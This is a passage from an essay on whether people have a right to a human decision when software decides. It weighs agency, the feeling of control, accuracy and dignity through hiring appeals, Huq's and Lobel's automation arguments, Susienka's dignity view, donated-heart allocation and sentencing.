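A right to contest a decision can give the affected person the most control, because she can use it once she knows the result and can point the reviewer to what the program missed. It has little effect unless she can add new information and the reviewer has the time and authority to act on it. It also doesn't help people who never appeal.

Opting out gives a person complete control over who decides, but often little control over the outcome. Exclusion, which bans automated decisions, gives her the least control because it applies whatever she does. It is also hard to enforce when recruiters rely on software, because a ban on automated rejection may not stop a recruiter from following an AI summary.

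If a program could consider new evidence and correct its mistakes as well as a human, people could contest a decision without a human reviewer. A human decision therefore restores agency only where humans respond to people better than the available software does. This may often be true when the software is a simple scoring program, but it depends on the particular reviewer and program and could change as either improves.

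### A proposal to replace the right

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, would abandon the general right. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) he considers the reasons for it, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to use other mechanisms to foster human agency.

His discussion outline, *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), sorts these mechanisms by their relation to "the loop", the process that produces each decision. "Before the loop", people the system will affect help shape it; "after the loop", they can challenge its decisions; and "above the loop", someone regularly reviews the effects of the whole system. He would ban automation only for specific decisions.

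In a 2023 blueprint for workplace software, he and his colleagues propose such a ban only for dismissals. They argue that dismissal does unique harm, and that people would end up rubber-stamping decisions if the law required their involvement in too many. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes somewhat further and requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account.

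The blueprint's right of review is stronger than a bare appeal. Workers could obtain written reasons, discuss the facts with a competent person and add to them, and have a human review the decision and correct it if it was wrong. Adams-Prassl would abandon the general restriction on automated decisions, but this right of review is itself a right to a human decision, in the form that gives people the most control.

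Part of the blueprint serves the agency of people other than the person affected by the decision. It focuses especially on managers who have lost control to software, and it gives consultation rights to workers' representatives. The payroll manager has no such representative at the company because it has not hired her.

Collective influence could still help her more than an appeal. Suppose a carers' organisation persuades the company to stop rejecting people for long gaps. In the hypothetical example, that would raise her chance of being shortlisted from zero to 0.80, compared with 0.60 under the attentive reviewer. But if the organisation would have succeeded without her, she has no control over the change under the formula.

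## Does the feeling of control matter, or control itself?

Suppose the payroll manager appeals, and a recruiter calls her. He asks about her father, takes notes and promises that the company will look at everything again. Two days later she receives a personal letter confirming the rejection. She is disappointed, but she believes she had a real chance. In fact, the company has never allowed its reviewers to change a score, so appealing gave her no control over being shortlisted, since her chance was zero whether or not she appealed.

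If people need only a sense of agency, this company has done nearly everything the agency argument requires. Most people would say it had cheated her. A defender of the argument who agrees with them must think that actual control matters and that the feeling of control is only indirect evidence of it. That feeling can mislead in either direction. An applicant whose letter improved her chances may feel powerless because nobody told her that it counted.

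A right to a human decision also requires a reviewer who can change the result. Someone who thinks only the feeling of control matters can defend this requirement only on practical grounds, such as the risk that applicants will find out the reviewer is powerless.

### Settings that do nothing

In *The illusion of control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues used interviews and an online experiment to study settings meant to change what people see in a social media feed. People were more satisfied with their feed when it came with a setting, whether or not the setting worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, they often blamed themselves, even if the setting worked at random.

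An appeal that can't change the decision might satisfy applicants in the same way, but a later experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025), Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, had 762 American adults browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that showed them a random seventh of the feed, and some had no slider. In the 2018 study, a fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. This time the largest difference between any two groups was equivalent to 0.13 points.

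One reason is that only 28% of the people with the fake slider used it. Using it raised the estimated chance that they felt in control from 8% to 12%, and they were slightly more satisfied as a result. Hsu and colleagues think these people expected the slider to improve the feed and judged the feed accordingly. They also suggest that the effect was larger in 2018 because the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider brought up new ones, which may have been useful.

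In follow-up experiments with 123 Twitter users, people who had a slider but left it alone also felt more in control, yet they were no more satisfied. Hsu and colleagues suspect that people understood "I felt in control" in different ways. Those who left the slider alone may have meant that they could have used it, while those who used it may have meant that they had changed the feed. Rejected applicants might also understand the statement differently depending on whether they had appealed.

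People may also be harder to fool than research on the illusion of control suggested. In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) found across 17 experiments with 10,825 people that having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances. A company might still fool its applicants, because few of them know how often its appeals succeed.

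### The case for the feeling

The best defence of the feeling-only view is that feeling in control benefits people whether or not they are in control. Klusowski and colleagues note that psychologists have suggested even illusory control has psychological and physiological benefits. If nursing-home residents gained from feeling in control, the gain may have depended on what they believed. Motivation could also depend on belief. An applicant who thinks employers listen may keep applying until one hires her, instead of giving up because she thinks nothing she does matters.

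But this defence values the feeling for its effects, so a company would owe rejected applicants whatever produced those effects most reliably, perhaps a few sessions with a careers adviser. The feeling can also do harm. If the payroll manager believes she had a fair chance to change the decision, she may blame herself when it stands, as people did with the random settings. She may also spend a week on a hopeless appeal instead of applying elsewhere. Even the gain in motivation is useful only if she has some actual control, because persistence won't get her a job unless an employer responds to it.

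Some people accept being deceived when it benefits them. Hsu and colleagues mention lift and crossing buttons that do nothing, and a 2013 survey in which 76% of participants found a placebo treatment acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help. But a placebo may give a patient the relief she wants, while an appeal that cannot change the decision does not help the payroll manager get the job. It mainly benefits the company, which may face fewer complaints.

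### The experience machine

Suppose, though, that a deception had no bad effects and nobody ever discovered it. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A person would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, convinced that she was writing a great novel or making a friend. If only experiences matter, people have every reason to plug in. Nozick thought they would refuse, partly because they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. In a later version (1989), he added that people want to actually choose, not just appear to.

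He also described a "result machine", which would produce in the world whatever a person would have achieved herself. Someone who refuses to use it wants to bring about the right outcome herself, not just to have it. A perfectly accurate screening program would not satisfy this wish. But many applicants would presumably be delighted with a result machine that got them the job.

Surveys confirm that most people would not plug in to the experience machine. The share who refused was 84% in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) and 71% in *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the most convincing version of the argument is that so many people care about reality, and the best explanation is that reality has value in itself. The survey figures do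 not prove that it does.

Critics have proposed other explanations for why people refuse the machine. About a third of those who refused in Weijers's study seemed to ignore the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others may prefer the life they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay. Weijers concludes that a less biased scenario neither refutes nor supports the view that only mental states matter to well-being. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions About the Experience Machine*, replies to critics of the thought experiment, and philosophers still disagree about it.

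A more ordinary example of Nozick's is closer to the payroll manager's appeal. A man takes pride in his art, unaware that the critics and friends who praise it are laughing at him behind his back. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however happy it felt. The example has no tank or electrodes that might put people off. Like the artist, the payroll manager is pleased because she wrongly believes that people took her seriously. The example suggests that feelings are not all that matters, but it does not show how much actual control matters by comparison. Nozick thought that the machine's pleasures might be acceptable in limited doses.

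### Scanlon's three reasons for wanting a choice

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of why control matters does not start from how control feels. He set it out in his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, and returned to it in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013). In the lecture *Health Care and Responsibility* (2019), he says that people have a choice when what happens depends on how they respond to the alternatives under certain conditions. He gives three kinds of reason for wanting to have a choice.

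People have an instrumental reason to choose for themselves when doing so makes them more likely to get what they want. Diners usually order their own food because they know what they like. But a diner who can't read the menu's language may do better to let a friend order.

People have a representational reason to make a choice themselves if the result would then reflect their own tastes, feelings or judgement. Scanlon elsewhere calls such reasons demonstrative or expressive. For example, he wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would be more likely to pick something she likes.

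Symbolic reasons concern a person's standing. If people like her normally make a certain choice for themselves, denying her that choice implies that she is not competent to make it. Teenagers may feel humiliated for this reason when their mothers insist on choosing clothes for them.

Instrumental reasons apply to the payroll manager even though the company decides, because she can want to influence a decision without wanting to make it. In the earlier example, planning to appeal to the attentive reviewer raised a qualified applicant's chance of being shortlisted from 0.80 to 0.92, which gives her a reason to want the appeal. But if the company abolished appeals and bought a better program that wrongly rejected only 5 in 100 qualified applicants, her chance would be 0.95. She would then have an instrumental reason to give up her say, like the diner who can't read the menu.

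Representational reasons mostly do not apply to the hiring decision itself, which expresses the company's judgement of the payroll manager. Scanlon feels strongly about choosing his own career and where to work, but he can choose only among the jobs that employers offer him. The payroll manager can still choose how to describe the eighteen months with her father. She loses this choice if the form has room only for dates, whether a human or a program reads it.

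Choosing can also express something a person would rather not. If a friend of his and a stranger both wanted a job, Scanlon might prefer that the outcome not depend on him, so that nobody could take it as his verdict on their merits. For the same reason, a recruiter might want a program to reject applicants.

Symbolic reasons depend on how the company treats other people. No one expects applicants to decide whether a company hires them, so the payroll manager isn't insulted when she can't. But if the company let applicants for senior posts discuss its doubts with a recruiter and left payroll applicants to the program, she could fairly conclude that it thought her explanation not worth hearing. Her complaint would be weaker if every applicant went through the same program. Scanlon similarly thinks that laws restricting people for their own good are easier to justify when they do not treat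 any particular group as inferior.

Tom Walker has applied the symbolic value of choice to health care, according to *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. A patient may value having a choice even if she intends to let her doctor make it. A right of appeal could have the same value for applicants who never use it, if others in their position normally have that right.

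Scanlon also thinks that having a choice can weaken a person's grounds for complaint. Suppose a gym warns its members that it is closing and will give away anything still in their lockers after 1 April. A member who means to collect his racquet but forgets has no complaint against the gym, because it gave him a fair opportunity to keep the racquet, even though he never decided to give it up.

A company with a fair appeal process could justifiably tell an applicant who missed the deadline to appeal that she had her chance. A company whose reviewers had no power to change decisions could not, however satisfied its applicants were, because their appeals could never affect the outcome. If only the feeling of control mattered, the two companies would be equally justified in saying this whenever their applicants felt the same.

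### Understanding a decision one cannot change

Someone with no influence over a decision may still have a claim to understand it. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham base this claim on respect for autonomy and illustrate it with two American cases.

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas applied for a job at the Red Cross. The Red Cross turned her down after a background check listed a drug charge against a different Catherine Taylor, in Illinois. ChoicePoint, the company that produced the report, said it could not alter the sources of its data, so the next employer to request an instant report would see the same charge. Taylor later found at least ten other companies supplying false reports about her.

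In the other case, Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her flat after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. A screening product called CrimSAFE reported that he had a disqualifying criminal record, though no court had ever convicted him of a crime. The property manager refused him a tenancy, though the report did not give even the manager the date, nature or outcome of any charge.

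Rubel and colleagues distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively according to one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to control one's own beliefs and attitudes. Taylor needed information for her practical agency, because once she knew about the mix-up, she could dispute the report or warn the next employer. In their view, a person has a claim to information about a decision system if the system has restricted what she can do in an important part of her life and the information would help her correct or reduce the damage. Under similar conditions, she also has a claim to correct false data.

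Rubel and colleagues argue that cognitive agency gives people a claim to understand any high-stakes decision about them, even if they can't do anything about it. So Arroyo was entitled to know that an automated check had kept her son out of her home and that it took no account of his condition, so she could decide what to think of it. They build on the philosopher Thomas Hill's argument that even a kind lie is an affront to a person's autonomy, because it prevents her from understanding her own situation. Withholding information can have the same effect.

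These claims are stronger when a system is presented as judging people on things they are responsible for, such as a criminal record. Other considerations can outweigh them, including the cost of providing the information.

If the payroll manager knew that the gap had counted against her, she could explain it at the top of her next application, which would serve her practical agency. She could also stop wondering whether a former employer had given her a bad reference, and decide whether the rule was unjust. The powerless appeal leaves her worse off in both respects, because she wastes effort on it and misunderstands what happened.

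But if the company admits that nothing she wrote could have changed her score, she will probably feel less in control than if she believed the sham appeal was real, even though she now has more cognitive agency. Respecting a person's autonomy and giving her a sense of agency can therefore require opposite actions, so an argument for one does not automatically support the other.

Rubel and colleagues think their argument also supports the right in Article 22. A human can oversee a system properly only if someone can understand it, and that understanding makes it possible to explain the system's decisions to the people affected. When an explanation is not possible, because the system is too complicated or because applicants could exploit the details, a human who understands the system can check the decision on the applicant's behalf. This is a good reason to involve a human, but that person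 could do the job without contacting the applicant, who might feel no more in control than before.

### A warranted sense of agency

A middle position is that a sense of agency is valuable when real influence warrants it. Nozick's view that people want their important emotions to fit the facts offers some support for this. On this position, the powerless appeal gives the payroll manager nothing of value, but she also misses something if her letter counts and she never learns that it did.

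Researchers could test how far people's sense of agency is warranted by asking applicants how much they think an appeal improves their chances. Suppose qualified applicants whom the program has rejected say 40 percentage points on average, but the reviewer overturns only 5% of wrongful rejections. They overestimate their control by

0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35

People can also underestimate their control. For example, some of the many Medicare patients who never appealed may have wrongly thought that appealing was pointless. An organisation that published the success rates of its appeals would help people correct both overestimates and underestimates.

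Accurate beliefs are not enough, however, because a company could give applicants no influence and tell them so. A defender of the middle position must therefore require some real influence as well, and explain what the feeling adds to it. The feeling matters partly because an applicant who thinks appeals are hopeless will probably not make one, so her belief affects whether she benefits from the right.

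It is less clear that the feeling adds anything for people who do appeal. Suppose two applicants appeal to the attentive reviewer, and each has a 60% chance of success, as the company has told them. One believes it, while the other is a pessimist who doesn't and appeals only because her sister insists. The pessimist feels worse, but the company has given her the same influence and the same honest information, and it is hard to see what more it owes her. If that is right, the company's duty is to provide influence and information, and it can fulfil that duty even if an applicant never feels in control.

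## Can the interest in agency outweigh a more accurate machine decision?

Giving people influence over decisions takes time and money, and it can lead to more mistakes. If a company's software chooses better than its recruiters do, a right to a human decision may harm some of the applicants who exercise it, as well as other people who never asked for a human decision. Defenders of the agency argument therefore have to show that the interest in agency outweighs these drawbacks.

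### When does an interest ground a right?

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard account of how an interest can ground a right. In *The Nature of Rights* (1988), he argues that a person has a right if, other things being equal, some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. A duty replaces some of the reasons a person would otherwise weigh, so a company with a duty to hear appeals can't skip them in a busy week just to save money.

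Raz adds that the duty must make a significant difference to the interest. In the loan study, however, people thought that a new decision by a human gave an applicant no more influence than a review by the same program. If that is typical, even a very strong interest in agency would not justify a right to a human decision, because a human decision would do too little to serve that interest.

An interest gives rise to no right if other people's interests outweigh it so completely that it justifies no duty. If they rule out only some duties, the right exists but is narrower. Raz's example is free speech, which people have a right to even though they have no right to libel anyone. Similarly, the payroll manager's interest in agency might require the company to give reasons and consider her reply, but not to employ a human to do either.

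A right can also create new duties when circumstances change. Raz thinks the right to political participation now requires governments to publish their plans and reasons because state bureaucracies have become so complex. A defender of the right to a human decision could similarly argue that people have always had an interest in influencing those who judge them, but that this interest required no special duty while all judges were human. The duty to provide a human decision could lapse if software one day responds to people as well as humans do.

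Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, objects that rights of this kind are too fragile. On Raz's theory, we have to weigh the burdens a right would impose before we know whether it exists. If saving a drowning child would place too great a burden on the only bystander, the child has no right to be saved by him. Preda finds it more plausible that the child always has the right and that the bystander may sometimes be justified in infringing it. On her reading of Raz, the payroll manager could have a right against a large company but none against a firm that can't afford a reviewer. That would be awkward for anyone who hopes the right to a human decision will become a universal human right.

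### Who pays for a human decision?

Some of the harm from less accurate decisions falls on the decision subject. In the earlier example, opting out lowered a qualified applicant's chance of being shortlisted from 0.80 to 0.70. This is a rather weak reason to deny her the choice. Raz points out that a person can have a right that is against her interests overall, such as ownership of property that is more trouble than it is worth. If the company tells her the odds, she can decide whether to accept a chance ten percentage points lower to have a human read her application.

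Delay is different because it affects everyone in the queue. Nevada's employment department planned to have Google's software draft rulings on unemployment benefits, with a human referee reviewing each one. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the department expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. If referees' time limits how many rulings the department can issue, the three hours spent on one claimant under the old procedure could instead go to rulings for 36 people. People waiting for unemployment benefits may have no other income. But a referee with five minutes per case may do little more than sign the draft.

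Mistakes can also fall on other people, and human review can add to them even when the reviewer is good. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the payroll manager's company, and 200 of them are qualified. The program correctly rejects 700 unqualified applicants and wrongly rejects 40 qualified ones. They all appeal. The reviewer overturns 60% of the wrongful rejections but also, by mistake, 3% of the correct ones. The net gain in correct decisions is

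0.60 × 40 − 0.03 × 700 = 24 − 21 = 3

Now suppose the company buys a better program, which wrongly rejects only 10 qualified applicants and is otherwise the same. With the same reviewer, the result is

0.60 × 10 − 0.03 × 700 = 6 − 21 = −15

The reviewer is as accurate as before, but has fewer mistakes to correct and just as many correct decisions that they might wrongly overturn. With these figures, appeals reduce the number of mistakes only if the program wrongly rejects more than 35 qualified applicants (0.03 × 700 / 0.60).

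A wrongful rejection, which may lose a qualified applicant a job, is worse than a wasted interview, which may take an hour of the company's time. If it is four times as bad, the appeals are still worth having, since 4 × 6 = 24 is more than 21. But if the company has a fixed number of interviews to offer, an unqualified applicant who wins an appeal may take a qualified applicant's place. The reviewer's success rate could also change, because a better program's remaining mistakes might be unusual cases that humans handle well, or cases that nobody could get right.

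As software improves, human review becomes harder to defend on grounds of accuracy. Arguments from agency and dignity do not depend on humans making fewer mistakes, so defenders of the right will have to rely on them more, although the arguments themselves become no stronger. While human review also improved accuracy, defenders did not have to say how much agency was worth. With the better program, they have to argue that the chance to appeal to a human is worth 15 extra mistakes for every 1,000 applicants. Job seekers in the hiring experiment valued a human decision about as much as a large cut in wrongful rejections, but they could speak only for themselves, not for applicants who might lose a place because of someone else's appeal.

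### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks it is a mistake to give up accuracy for the sake of agency. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) considers whether accuracy, participation, the chance to give reasons or wider social effects could justify the right, and concludes that none does in general.

He accepts that a person with no part in a decision may feel disempowered. But he suspects that the wish for a human is "little more than an aesthetic preference", which our children may not share. He also doesn't think dealing with a human is always more dignified. A welfare claimant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a hurry and perhaps dislikes her, and she might prefer a program that doesn't judge her character.

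Huq also doubts that appeals mainly help people who deserve to win. Catherine Taylor's background check listed someone else's drug charge, but Huq warns that for every Catherine there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor" who hopes to persuade a human to overturn the program's correct refusal. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the strength of the case. If an Elizabeth wins a benefit from a limited budget, a needier person may go without. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk assessment tool made its predictions less accurate.

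Huq would rather correct the system than individual decisions. If a program leaves out an important factor, its owner should improve the data or change the factors it uses, and a human who overturns decisions one at a time may only delay this. Huq therefore suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the program must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the usual standards of its industry. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work.

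Under this right, someone whom a good program misjudges has not necessarily been wronged. Huq compares her to a defendant in a criminal trial. Courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which means society tolerates some wrongful convictions.

But the same legal systems let convicted people appeal. A society can accept that its courts will make mistakes and still owe each convicted person a way to point one out. An audit may show that a program is right about 98% of people without identifying Catherine Taylor as one of the other 2%, and she is the person most likely to know. Huq acknowledges that appeals can also reveal faults that affect many people. On Raz's theory, this strengthens the case for a right, because an interest can ground a right partly through its usefulness to others. For example, journalists have a right to protect their sources mainly because the public benefits.

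This reply justifies giving people a way to challenge the decision, but the challenge need not involve a human. Huq's right could include such a challenge if it required a well-calibrated program to accept corrections and reconsider.

### Better by whose standard?

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, develops Huq's argument in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argues that if machines do better than humans in the respects that matter, there is at least a prima facie case against a right to lower-quality human decisions. He makes an exception for fundamental value choices and for unique cases. He also expects attitudes to change. The shopping site eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers with an automated tool, and customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. People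 who now wait years for an official to decide their case might welcome something similar, and Coglianese suggests they may eventually demand a right to a machine decision.

It is hard to say what makes one decision better than another. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (Susienka, 2026) describes a bank that cares most about avoiding bad loans, so it accepts a program that also rejects many people who would have repaid. The program may be excellent by the bank's standard, but the rejected applicants would judge it by a different one, which might include the chance to make their case. Coglianese can accept some of this, since his standard includes due process as well as accuracy. But then counting mistakes can't settle whether a human or a machine decides better, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give agency.

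Coglianese's eBay example is also less useful for government decisions, because claimants can't take their business elsewhere. He himself warns in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* that even a responsibly automated government could lack human empathy.

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, goes further than either of them. *Automation Rights* (Lobel, 2024) calls for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, wherever it outperforms people, and for a ban on human intervention in some circumstances. Lobel finds it strange that laws most firmly require a human when the stakes are high, since that is when mistakes do the most harm. In her view, people hold AI to an absolute standard and forget how often humans fail. She wants lawmakers to compare the two on performance, reach, explainability, how easily failures can be traced, potential to improve, and liability.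 She attributes part of the preference for humans to a bias towards the familiar, and cites experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide.

Aviation is her best example. Airliners are allowed to fly only a thousand feet above or below each other if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is on. Passengers accept this, and few would want the pilot to take over for the sake of human agency.

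But everyone on board wants the same outcome, and no passenger has a case to put to the autopilot. An applicant or a defendant often has a case to make, and may disagree with the decision-maker about the right outcome. Even if software should make the first decision, it doesn't follow that nobody should be able to question it. Besides, if automation is a right, a person should normally be able to waive it. An applicant who fears prejudice could insist on the program, and the payroll manager could insist on a recruiter. To deny her that choice, Lobel would have to show that it harms other people, as dangerous driving does. Sometimes it will, but the program's greater accuracy is not enough to show this.

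### Do humans and machines have the same duties?

Current law often gives people more rights when software is involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the UK right to meaningful information about a decision's logic now covers only significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Neither right would help the payroll manager if a recruiter glanced at her application and threw it away.

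Some philosophers think this difference is arbitrary. They defend a symmetry thesis, which holds that a decision is not morally suspect just because a machine made it. They judge a decision by its content and the reasons for it. They add that purely automated decisions hardly exist, because people choose the data, set the cut-offs and decide to use the program. The company can answer for all of these choices.

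On this view, the right to an explanation comes from deliberative agency, a person's ability to form judgements and plans and act on them for her own reasons. She can't exercise this ability without knowing certain things. She has a right to an explanation if the missing knowledge matters to her central goals and some person or institution is responsible for providing it. The payroll manager meets both conditions. Until she knows why the company rejected her, she can't sensibly decide whether to appeal, retrain or rewrite her application, and only the company can tell her. She may need a justification of the rule about career gaps as well as a list of the factors in her score.

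This argument from agency concerns what a person can do rather than how much control she feels, so it avoids the problem of the company that makes applicants feel influential when they are not. It also doesn't essentially depend on a human making the decision. If the program's decision comes with reasons the payroll manager can use and a real chance to dispute them, it supports her deliberative agency better than a decision by a recruiter who reads her file and explains nothing.

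One objection is that software operates on a different scale. If a hundred companies bought the same screening program, the same fault would affect all of the payroll manager's applications to them, whereas a hundred recruiters would probably disagree about her. Supporters of the symmetry thesis can agree that automated decisions threaten people's agency more often in practice. That may justify stricter duties for companies that use software, such as testing it and explaining its results. It justifies a human decision only if a human would solve the problem, and a recruiter who follows the shared program would not.

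Deliberative agency therefore supports a right to reasons and appeal more directly than a right to a human decision. A human may still have to give the reasons or hear the appeal where software does either badly. A language model can now discuss a decision at length, but its explanation is useful to the payroll manager only if it gives the actual reasons the program marked her down.

### A decision that somebody owns

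Philosophers who think a human decision matters regardless of accuracy need a different argument. Susienka argues from dignity that letting a machine make certain decisions wrongs the person affected, even if human experts would have reached the same result.

Susienka's argument uses the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which means giving proper weight to what someone is. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the example of respecting someone as a dentist by taking their being a dentist into account when deciding what to do. Respecting someone as a person means giving proper weight to their being a person. Susienka thinks that when a court sends someone to prison for life or an insurer refuses to pay for life-saving treatment, this respect requires a human who understands what the decision means for that person's life and takes responsibility for it. She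 calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, a machine can't do this because it isn't self-aware and doesn't share human vulnerability, and neither can an official who reads out the machine's result without endorsing it.

The duty is clearest where people already have a special relationship, as judges do with defendants and doctors with patients. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions also damage their own dignity, because they lose the habit of taking responsibility for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person may start to wonder whether the law should require it.

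This argument explains several things that the agency argument can't. It explains why many people would object if a program alone decided to end an unconscious patient's treatment, even though the patient has no sense of agency to protect. It also explains why someone might want to exclude machines from a decision altogether, without waiting for the affected person to ask. And the argument still holds if the human decision-maker takes control for herself and gives the affected person none, because on this account the human's task is to take responsibility.

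Susienka's main claim assumes that the machine and the human would be equally accurate, and she does not say how many extra mistakes dignity could justify. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option, for instance when the alternative is a long delay, and she would not stop people who have suffered biased treatment from human judges from choosing an AI judge. She also doubts that a human who supervises a program and seldom overrules it bears the moral weight of the decision, so many of the human reviewers that current law requires would not satisfy her.

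Huq would object that "dignity" is too vague to settle the matter. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices used the word in five senses. Susienka's version is more precise than most, but Huq's point about hurried officials still applies to it. A judge who sentences forty people in a morning may recognise none of them. At most, her argument shows that people are entitled to a human who gives them proper attention, which requires much more of an official than signing a decision.

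### Hiring, donated hearts and prison sentences

In hiring, the case for giving applicants some agency is fairly strong because the extra mistakes do fairly little harm. If the company hears appeals and makes 15 more mistakes for every 1,000 applicants, most of those mistakes will be unnecessary interviews. A large employer can afford those interviews, and its applicants gain a chance to correct errors that could keep them out of work. On Raz's theory, their interest could therefore ground a duty to give reasons and to reconsider, even if this made the company's decisions slightly less accurate. Whether a human has to do the reconsidering depends on how well the software responds to reasons. Susienka's argument adds less here than elsewhere, because a recruiter and an applicant are usually strangers with no special duties to each other.

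The balance is very different for donated hearts in France, where one patient gets a heart only if another goes without. Suppose 80 out of 100 recipients survive when the score allocates the hearts, and 77 survive when a committee meets the candidates and chooses. Giving candidates a hearing would then lead to three more deaths per 100 recipients. It is hard to believe that anyone's interest in agency could justify this, or that the patients themselves would want it.

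The patients' interest in agency can still justify other duties, such as letting them check their data and consulting them about the score itself. Consultation matters because the score must balance urgency against the likely benefit of a transplant, a kind of value choice that Coglianese would leave to humans. People can make that choice in advance and have a program apply it. A human decision in each case might conflict with the duties Susienka has in mind, since every doctor has a special duty to her own patient and someone has to be fair to all the patients. Susienka's argument may instead require a doctor to take responsibility for telling a patient where she stands and why.

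Accuracy is harder to define for a prison sentence. A program can predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and later events may prove it right or wrong, but they cannot show what punishment he deserved. Huq thinks machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, so his case for automation applies to the prediction but not to the whole sentence. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin set a similar limit in 2016, when it ruled that a risk score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community.

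Even the prediction involves disputed values. Lobel writes that algorithms such as COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate the risk of reoffending, reduce racial bias overall. Susienka, by contrast, writes that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as low-risk more often than black defendants. The company that owns COMPAS rejects many of these criticisms. Huq notes that common measures of false alarms can't all be made equal between groups at once, so somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters most.

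Human discretion in sentencing also has serious drawbacks. American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very simple algorithm, until the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and one study found that being assigned to a harsh judge could add six months to a defendant's sentence. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. What a defendant says before sentencing may therefore influence one judge but not another.

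That is a stronger reason to limit judges' discretion than to remove judges. Perhaps they should have to explain any departure from the guidelines, and defendants should be able to appeal. A defendant's interest in being heard is strongest when he could spend years in prison. No other candidate is competing with him for the same place, although future victims and other defendants still have a stake in the result. But agency can't be the whole reason for wanting a judge, because many people would still think a human being should have to look at the defendant and pass the sentence even if the law fixed the penalty and nothing he said could change it.
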